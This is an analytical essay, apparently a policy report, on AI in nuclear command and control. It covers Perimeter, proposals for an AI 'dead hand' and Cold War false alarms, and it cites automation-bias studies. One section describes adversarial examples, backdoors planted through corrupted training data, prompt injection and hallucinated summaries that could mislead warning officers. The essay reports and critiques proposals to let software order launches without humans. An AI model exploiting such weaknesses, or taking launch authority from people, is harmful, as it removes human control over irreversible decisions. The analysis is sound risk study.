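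AI could influence nuclear decisions even if nobody decided to install it in the nuclear system. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is a Pentagon project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. With AI combining and analysing the data, a ship could fire at a target that a satellite had found. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System is similarly intended to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. Both projects concern conventional war, and Hays notes that the Air Force has not formally made its system part of nuclear operations.

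Conventional and nuclear forces share much of their equipment. Using the same missiles, satellites or networks for both kinds of mission is called entanglement. The hardened satellites that would carry a nuclear order mostly handle conventional traffic, and some missile warning radars also serve missile defence.

Suppose that during a war over Taiwan, software on the conventional network labels a group of Chinese missile launchers as preparing to fire. An analyst passes the label to STRATCOM, where an officer includes it in a briefing on the nuclear threat. An AI judgement has then reached the president's advisers, even though no one has put AI into the launch procedure. The advisers may not know that the judgement came from a program.

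American commanders want closer links between conventional and nuclear systems. In October 2024 Cotton said superiority in AI "allows for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). Hays also wants any AI tools for nuclear planning to fit in with CJADC2, but insists that other modernisation goals must not compromise nuclear safety and control. That may be difficult, because the Pentagon under Hegseth wants new commercial models in service within 30 days, and a nuclear system's normal certification takes longer than that.

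### How far the United States has gone

AI and older automation already have supporting roles in or around American NC3. The clearest examples are the rule-based warning programs and Pathfinder. Mishra and Reiner also list predictive maintenance, language software that searches intelligence reports, and image recognition that monitors mobile launchers and submarines. But they sometimes blur the line between what the military already uses and what it could use. For example, they describe monitoring nuclear submarines in "real time", but the source they cite is about open-source tools, which are more likely to detect a submarine in port than one hiding at sea.

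Published statements show growing interest in AI but reveal little about installed systems. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner see this change as evidence that integration is gaining momentum. But Cotton also said that STRATCOM needed data scientists and computing platforms that could work at several levels of secrecy, and spoke of bridging "the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems. This suggests that much of the work had yet to start.

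Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued in the same direction. According to Salem, in *STRATCOM*, Correll said at STRATCOM's 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon's current tasks include modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these separately, so the remark does not show that AI is going into the nuclear command system itself.

Other observers disagree about the pace. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told the online journal War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They saw some progress, such as in the cybersecurity of NC3, but thought the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. That month *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an article in The New Republic, argued from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements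 that AI was already on its way into the nuclear arsenal. The article dealt mainly with "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy missile launch and disable the missile before it takes off.

Both accounts could be right. Software that searches for North Korean missiles may belong to an intelligence or missile defence programme, so a department would not count it as nuclear AI when listing its priorities, even though its results would matter greatly in a nuclear crisis. Scharre and Depp seem more reliable on what the Pentagon is doing inside NC3, but the magazine has a point about the work just outside it. The Pentagon's reported use of AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran shows that this kind of work is already well advanced.

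In January 2026 Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Since 2022 the United States has also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond who gives the order, but still leaves room for a good deal of AI. An officer who approved a language model's summary would be in the loop, even if the model had left out the one report showing that an alarm was false.

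Technical limits may slow integration more than policy does. Mishra and Reiner point out that the military has less suitable training data than commercial companies, and that it still cannot rely on AI to withstand deliberate deception or to work safely when communications fail. Nuclear planners have traditionally preferred programs that always give the same output for the same input and whose reasoning a person can check. A language model's reasoning often cannot be checked, and in its usual settings the model can give different outputs for the same input.

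### What outsiders can tell about China and Russia

There is much less evidence about the other two countries. China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It had also told the United Nations that year that every country has a responsibility to manage the risks of military AI, but it was answering a question about autonomous weapons generally. It is unclear from the official account of Xi's July 2026 remarks on an "intelligent military system" whether he included nuclear command. None of these statements shows what software China's Rocket Force uses.

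Chinese military writings are more informative about the army's hopes for AI and its fears of American AI than about what it has installed. A researcher's proposal is weak evidence that an army has adopted the idea, and American military journals are also full of ideas that the Pentagon never adopted.

Outsiders can infer a little from China's equipment. If its warning satellites are as fast as the Pentagon reports, computers almost certainly process their signals before people see them. The computers could be running rule-based programs much like the older American ones. China is building its warning system now, so it could include machine learning from the start instead of adding it to decades-old equipment. But China has less experience than the United States in running such a system and learning what causes false alarms.

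China usually keeps its warheads apart from its missiles. Crews would need time to fetch and mount the warheads before a launch, and foreign satellites might see them doing it. AI software that planned these movements and tracked the warheads could make the force more ready without having any part in the decision to fire.

Russia has a longer history of nuclear automation, including Perimeter, a Soviet-era system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Russia's 2024 submission to the United Nations on autonomous weapons proposed a definition and legal limits, but was not specifically about nuclear command. In the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, and Chris McGuire, who worked on Russian nuclear weapons at the State Department, discuss how the United States and Russia differ. The podcast's summary says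 that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, "but Russia does". This American judgement about Russia's situation does not establish that Russia has used modern AI to automate its chain of command.

Hays expects the United States and China to put increasingly sophisticated AI into their nuclear command systems. His forecast is plausible and fits Kristensen and Korda's view that machine learning already contributes to many such systems around the world. But American planners who treated the forecast as fact could start the kind of race described earlier.

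### The case for adding AI

Hays argues that AI in NC3 could give the president more time, which is perhaps the most attractive argument for using it. Clearer warning data would allow a longer conference with more people. Suppose it takes eight minutes to confirm an attack and brief the president, and another five for an order to reach the missile crews and for the missiles to launch. If the incoming intercontinental missile flies for 30 minutes, the president would have 17 minutes to decide. If AI halved the time needed for confirmation and briefing, he would have 21.

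For a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight time, the same change would give him three minutes instead of none. These times are invented, but they illustrate that AI would help most when people had the least time to check its work.

The president might not get the extra time. Cotton wanted AI to "accelerate" decisions, and a staff that can brief the president sooner may also expect an answer sooner. The United States could gain far more time without AI by relying on its submarines and waiting for the attack to end, though it deliberately does not say whether it would. China's second-strike capability is weaker, so a few extra minutes of reliable warning might matter more to Chinese leaders than to American ones. A system that provided such warning would also make it easier for China to adopt launch on warning.

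A more modest argument is that AI could catch signals people miss. People struggle to watch hundreds of data streams at once, and a program might notice a faint missile track or a connection between two reports that no analyst had compared. If one of these was the first sign of an attack, the president would hear about it sooner. The program might also prevent an alert by showing that a suspicious reading was only sunlight on a cloud. Either benefit would require testing the program under conditions that resemble a real attack, including an enemy trying to fool it.

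Supporters also argue that AI would strengthen deterrence, because an enemy would have less hope of cutting the president off from his forces. Better cyber defence and communications could achieve this without giving AI any part in judging whether an attack had begun. Of the proposed uses, cyber defence has the strongest case, since an intrusion can spread faster than people can respond, and operators can usually restore a connection that the software blocked by mistake. During an actual attack they might not have time, so they would still need a way to run the most important links by hand.

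## Automated retaliation and the credibility of threats

Unlike most mistakes in cyber defence, a ballistic missile launch cannot be undone. Even so, some officials and analysts have considered letting a machine order nuclear retaliation, for two reasons. The first is that a leader may be unable to retaliate, because an attack on the capital could kill the leader or cut the lines to the missile crews. The second is that a leader may be unwilling to retaliate, because once the enemy's warheads have landed, firing back saves nobody and may bring a second salvo. A rival who expects the leader to reason this way may not believe the threat of retaliation.

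The older solution to the first problem was to authorize more people to launch. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Delegation does less to solve the second problem, because a general may also hesitate, while a computer would hesitate only if it were programmed to.

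### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", relied mostly on machinery. Almost everything publicly known about it comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers. Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, spoke to several of them and checked key details with American officials.

In his account, Perimeter did nothing until the General Staff, the highest military body, switched it on by sending part of the missiles' unlock code to a radio station near Moscow. Equipment at the station then checked for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both, it assembled a launch order and sent it to rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order by radio, and the nuclear missiles would launch without any help from their local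 crews.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the whole chain. A communications rocket took off from Kapustin Yar and relayed the launch order to an SS-18 missile, which flew from its silo towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

General Varfolomei Korobushin said in 1992 that triggering the system would have required a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure, according to Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine*. According to *Dead Hand System*, a page on the hobbyists' wiki HFUnderground, the system would shut down if the line to the General Staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for 15 minutes to an hour, on the assumption that someone was still alive to give the order.

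The main dispute is whether the people in the bunker had a choice about launching. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, write that the system passed launch authority to a low-ranking official in a protected bunker, who would then have decided whether to launch. A column in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, also describes a handful of duty officers making that decision. A second-hand account on Daily Kos (2009) adds that Soviet planners drew up a version without the officers but dropped it as too risky.

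The version with a human decision seems more likely, mainly because of Yarynich's first-hand knowledge. The two versions may also differ less than they seem to. If the launch needed the team to carry out a mechanical step, they could have stopped it by doing nothing, even if their orders did not allow it. It is less clear that three or four officers would have refused while underground, cut off from Moscow and with every instrument showing a nuclear attack.

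It is also uncertain what remains of Perimeter. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that it still works and that Russia has improved it. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. The Soviet version followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

### When automation makes war less likely

Automatic retaliation protects a country only by discouraging an attack. Let *p* be the chance that a rival attacks during a crisis if people control retaliation, and *q* the chance if a machine does. Let *f* be the chance that the machine launches when there has been no attack. Automation makes nuclear war less likely only if

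*p* − *q* > *f*

Making retaliation more certain does not always reduce the chance of attack. If a rival would gain 10 from a successful surprise attack and lose 100 if retaliation followed, any chance of retaliation above 10 per cent is enough to deter it, so raising that chance from 50 to 99 per cent adds no deterrence. An automated system can at most reduce the chance of attack to zero, so if it is more likely to launch by mistake than the rival would be to attack without it, it increases the overall risk of war even if it deters perfectly.

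The figures in this table are invented, and each row covers a single crisis. Each total is the sum of the two chances, which is a close approximation when both are small.

| Country | Attack, people in control (*p*) | Attack, machine in control (*q*) | Mistaken launch (*f*) | Total risk with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable missiles, good sensors | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Vulnerable missiles, poor sensors | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
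| Vulnerable missiles, good sensors, secret system | 2% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Submarines safe at sea, good sensors | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Automation helps only the country in the first row. The secret system in the third row resembles Perimeter. Yarynich called keeping Perimeter secret "utter stupidity" because the system could not deter an enemy who did not know about it.

However, Perimeter may have had another purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* recounts that Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, told Wired it was meant to restrain the Soviet side. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow anyway could wait to see whether a warning was real. Suppose the leaders in the third row also had a 1 per cent chance of launching on a false warning, and that Perimeter cut this to 0.3 per cent. The total risk would fall from 3 per cent to 2.8 per cent, so even the secret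 system would be slightly better than none. This explanation is flattering and comes from people involved with the system, but it fits the design, because Perimeter waited for explosions rather than acting on reports of incoming missiles.

Waiting for explosions also kept *f* low, as did the rule that the General Staff had to switch the system on. If a machine has a 0.5 per cent chance of a mistaken launch in a month-long crisis, leaving it on for ten years at the same monthly risk raises the chance of at least one to about 45 per cent, though the monthly risk would probably be lower in peacetime. Blair thought the risk of an accident was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis. In a conventional war, bombing might cut the lines to the General Staff, and a single nuclear accident near the sensors could then meet the remaining condition.

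### Should the United States build one?

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because new weapons leave less time to respond. They quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. A president cannot detect an attack, choose a response and send the order that quickly, so they suggested that the president decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. AI would then detect the attack, match it to one of the approved responses and direct the forces.

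Lowther and McGiffin were more cautious than their article's title suggests. They listed AI last of four options, after building forces better able to survive a first strike, adopting a policy of striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, and placing American missiles close enough to rivals to shorten their warning time too. They wrote that the country's choice among these was "not our primary concern". They also admitted that nobody can practise nuclear war over and over, the way a program can learn the board game Go.

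In 2024, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* took a firmer position than before and proposed a system with two modes. In manual mode, it would speed up warning and remind the president of the response he had chosen in peacetime. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy that he had done so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each step, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

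This system would be more dangerous than Perimeter in one important respect. In automatic mode it would launch on warning, while the incoming weapons were still in flight, whereas Perimeter needed evidence that nuclear weapons had exploded.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the time pressure is not as new as Lowther and McGiffin claim. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more warning, though they would not know exactly where it would land. For decades, submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington from off the coast. These points don't fully answer the worry about a hypersonic cruise missile fired from nearby, which is the scenario behind the six-minute figure.

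But a president does not need to respond to an attack within six minutes, because the United States always has missile submarines at sea. Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article barely mentions them. Lowther's best response would be that a surviving submarine is no use if the order never reaches it, and *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther 2019) does stress that the communications might fail. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and letters of last resort, sealed instructions telling a submarine's captain what to do if the government is gone. A captain could mistake a broken radio for the country's destruction, but he would have time to check before acting on the letter.

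An automated system would leave people much less time to correct its errors. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out enormous market value within minutes, though the market recovered. O'Brien adds that an enemy would feed the sensors false data before a war and destroy many of them once it began. A nuclear warning program might therefore have to work with much of its data missing, unlike a Go program, which always has the position of every piece.

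Lowther answered that people also make mistakes under stress, and that the United States has avoided nuclear disaster through layers of safeguards, which AI would need too. That is fair, but the safeguards work against the purpose of the system. If the algorithms disagree and the decision goes back to the president, he has even less than six minutes to make it. Algorithms that rely on the same satellites may nearly always agree, but then their agreement is weak evidence of an attack.

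The most useful part of the 2024 proposal is having the president go through possible attacks in peacetime. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision whether to launch without ever having practised it. This preparation would help any president, and it does not require automatic launch, since manual mode would also preserve the results. The case for automatic mode is weak for the United States because it has submarines.

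### Do automated threats work?

A machine could also support aggression. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows they must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that a government could do the same by putting a computer in charge of carrying out a nuclear threat, because fear of national suicide would not stop a computer.

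They tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

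The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly gave each of 800 members of the public one version. The second, in February 2024, used about 1,060 people and milder wording, which left out the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, showed 117 members of Parliament both versions in random order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, said how far they supported crossing it, and estimated the chance that Russia would launch by accident. The table shows the effect of automation on their answers. The MPs' percentages come from an earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025).

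| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Chance of accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

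The public found automated threats more believable in both experiments, but was clearly less willing to defy them in only one. MPs thought Russia no more likely to launch when the threat was automated, yet fewer of them supported crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters, but the experiment tested neither explanation. The nine-point difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

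Making the threat explicit mattered more to the MPs than automating it. They had first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Their average opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.39 when he made an ordinary nuclear threat and by another 0.18 when he automated it, so a leader could get most of the effect without giving up control over the use of nuclear weapons.

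It is hard to say how well these answers predict what leaders would do. Few MPs are nuclear experts, and most would have no direct part in the decision. Public opinion may still influence leaders. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) reports experiments in which strong public support made British parliamentarians and British and American officials more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons. But none of these experiments reproduced the pressure of a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat made to protect a conquest, so their results do not show whether a system like Perimeter would deter a nuclear attack on its owner.

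The survey also assumed away the hardest problem for a government making such a threat, which is proving that the machine is on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call their effects "meaningful but modest" and discuss bluffing. No government would show an enemy the program's code, because it might reveal a weakness, and a bluff would bring some of the benefit without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz think rivals would be more likely to believe a leader who was losing a war or known to distrust his generals.

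New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that leaders would be most reluctant to give a computer this power, but concedes that Perimeter is a counterexample. It is only a partial counterexample if officers in the bunker made the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz also think most leaders would refuse, but that a government afraid of losing its leadership in a first strike would be the most tempted. They recommend more survivable nuclear forces as the best protection against both that temptation and automated threats from others.

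Automating retaliation to make a threat credible also depends on the rival still being able to back down. If both sides automated their threats, neither could back down, and a mistaken launch by either system could trigger a launch by the other.

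## False alarms, misplaced trust and lost decision time

Unlike an automatic system, a leader who keeps control of the launch decision can refuse to act on a mistaken warning. But someone first has to recognise the mistake, usually within minutes, while relying almost entirely on machines for information about the supposed attack. Officers faced this problem several times during the Cold War.

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

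On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared at four command centres at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes an apparent all-out strike on command posts, bombers and land-based missiles. Bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president on board. Six minutes later, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliating, according to another Union of Concerned Scientists account.

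The usual explanation for the false alarm is that a technician mistakenly loaded a training exercise into a live computer at NORAD. NORAD's investigation took four months, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. Even then, the Pentagon's investigator said they could never reproduce the failure, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*.

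The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a simpler cause, a faulty chip. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random. Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe what followed in their Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At 2:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

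Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later engineers ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the bomber crews had to start their engines again.

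The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Within minutes he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In interviews years later, he said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and had not trusted the new system. Ground radars had not detected any missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhausts. Petrov was right, but his first reason was unreliable, since a real attack could begin with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

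1983 was also a bad year for such a mistake. A 1990 report by a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" that year, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

Smaller alarms were routine. American officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or about one every four days, according to Hart and Goldwater's figures. Four went to a second stage, which brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two of these were the November and June alarms. Another followed Soviet training launches, one of which had an unusual predicted impact area. In the fourth, a radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. This was probably the alarm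 that the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom about. Odom, a White House aide, said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. No alarm reached the third stage, which brings in the president.

### How much one alarm should count

An officer who receives an alarm has to combine it with how likely an attack seemed beforehand (the "prior"). Bayes' theorem gives the correct way to do this. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. If the prior chance of an attack at the time of a check is *p*, the chance after an alarm is

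0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*))

On a quiet day, the probability of an attack, *p*, might be one in a million. In 100 million checks there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them but also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of the alarms would be real. In a crisis in which *p* was one in a thousand, an alarm from the same detector would have a 91 per cent chance of being real.

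The table shows what a second alarm adds. The third row assumes that one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also triggers the second detector.

| Evidence | Prior of one in a million | Prior of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two alarms, one in ten errors shared | 9% | 99% |
| Two alarms, all errors shared | 1% | 91% |

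The last row resembles the false alarm of November 1979. All four command centres showed an attack because NORAD's computer had automatically sent it to them, according to a memorandum to the president cited by the National Security Archive, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single report. The satellite data were more useful because they did not depend on that computer.

The 91 per cent in the table does not mean a leader should believe a single alarm in a crisis. Jamming, damaged sensors and large numbers of conventional missiles might also make false alarms more common in a war. If one check in 100 gave a false alarm instead of one in 10,000, the 91 per cent would fall to 9 per cent. Nobody can measure the wartime rate in advance.

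### How AI could mislead

AI could improve the detector. Agahi mentions software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to rule out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. She adds that AI could recognise when a sensor is malfunctioning. In the example, cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that a quiet-day alarm was real from 1 to 9 per cent. About ten in eleven of these alarms would still be false, so an officer who believed them because the program was ten times better would usually be wrong.

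It is also hard to tell how accurate such a program is. Engineers can measure its false alarm rate in peacetime, and about 30,000 checks without a false alarm would give them 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. To be equally confident that the program caught at least 99 per cent of attacks, they would need to test it on about 300 attacks without a miss. They have only test launches and simulations to use in place of real attacks, and the false attack of 1979 was itself a simulation. A program trained on similar simulations might have rated that attack as more likely to be real than the officers did, because it resembled the program's training data.

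Developers can train a system on every known false alarm, such as sunlight on clouds, but not on kinds that have yet to occur. The problem is worse for warnings that come before any launch, because they may depend on judging what an opponent is about to do, which no radar can confirm. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Sylvia Mishra warns that a faulty reading of unusual military activity could lead a state to strike first.

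An opponent could also deceive the program with an adversarial example, which is an input altered, often slightly, to make a program misread it. An attacker would usually want a real missile to look harmless, but might also cause false alarms beforehand so that officers stopped believing them. The officers of June 1980 quickly rejected the bad data, but there was "an air of confusion" afterwards, and Senators Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed.

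Deception can work without interfering with the sensors. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an adversary could use fake audio or video to invent statements by a country's leaders. Suppose a fake speech convinced officers that the chance of attack, before any alarm, was one in a thousand rather than one in a million. An alarm that should have raised their estimate to 1 per cent would instead raise it to 91 per cent. Shanahan also expects adversaries to use language models for disinformation that distorts the signs of a coming war.

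Some attacks would exploit the software itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that corrupted training data or code can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can use later. The program might behave normally until it encountered a particular pattern, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to include. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in the text it is reading. Disconnecting the model from the internet would not solve this if its job was to read intercepted foreign messages.

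Language models also make things up even when nobody is attacking them. A summary might state that a radar had confirmed a launch when no radar report said so. A reader who took this for a second, independent alarm would go from 1 to 99 per cent confident that there had been a launch, because of a made-up sentence. Checking the original reports would expose the error but use up the time the summary was supposed to save. Shanahan thinks these models may be a more immediate risk than people realise, even when used outside the nuclear system, because their output can enter nuclear planning unlabelled. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

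A program's stated confidence can be misleading even when its error rates are as good as promised. Suppose engineers train the detector in the example on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks. Its output would then be based on a prior chance of attack of one half, and it would report an alarm as 99.99 per cent certain when the right figure on a quiet day would be 1 per cent. Engineers know how to correct for this, but they need a realistic prior, which depends on politics as well as physics. Agahi notes that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a genuine threat. A president who saw "99.99 per cent" on a screen would not know what assumptions about that context had produced the figure.

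Most of the evidence for these dangers comes from AI systems outside nuclear forces. It is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but it does not show how often they would mislead a nuclear warning centre.

### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile systems failed to identify friendly aircraft. Three people died, partly because the crews normally relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system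 had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

To test how people respond to advice, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten more rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds for each round. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right, and whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing.

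People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from an AI. The table gives Horowitz and Kahn's estimated probabilities.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest | Peak | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People's confidence in their ability to do the task also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

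These figures measure how much people rely on AI, but not how often they rely on it too much, because a changed answer counts the same whether the advice was good or bad. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many would have been sensible to take advice. The figures for the highest levels of AI background are less certain because very few people scored near the top, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

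The 2026 study comes closer to measuring automation bias. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public in 9 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

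The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. The study's totals imply that the public had roughly 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a person's first answer. Someone who was already right and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

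Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but the study cannot establish this. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, though the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The public also took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, while the cadets took it in 2025. Most encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to the matched public.

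A nuclear warning officer would probably find it harder than the studies' participants did to reject a machine's wrong answer. Participants in both studies gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a warning officer usually sees the alarm first. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, while a real warning program would be right almost every day. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies. However, the officer would have a stronger reason than any survey participant to doubt the machine, because acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

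### More time or less?

If AI encouraged faster decisions, a president could lose the extra time that Hays hopes it would provide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants at its workshop had this concern. There is some evidence for it from conventional war. Kahn and colleagues write that in the war against Iran, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System reportedly gave senior commanders, within minutes, information that used to take hours or days. The armed forces seem to have used much of that speed to attack more targets sooner.

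The time that AI saves may also come too early to be of much use. AI cannot make an intercontinental missile come into view of the ground radars any sooner. Suppose the satellite alarm now reaches the president five minutes after launch and the radar confirms it after ten. If AI cuts the five minutes to two, the president will have three more minutes to gather advisers, but will wait eight minutes instead of five for the radar confirmation. Deciding during that wait would mean acting on the 1 per cent alarm in the example. China's new warning satellites would have the same limitation.

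A rival's AI can also reduce the time commanders have to make decisions. If Chinese commanders thought American software could find their mobile missiles in minutes, they might feel pressure to decide before the Americans could strike. Any time their own AI saved might then only make up for the time they had lost.

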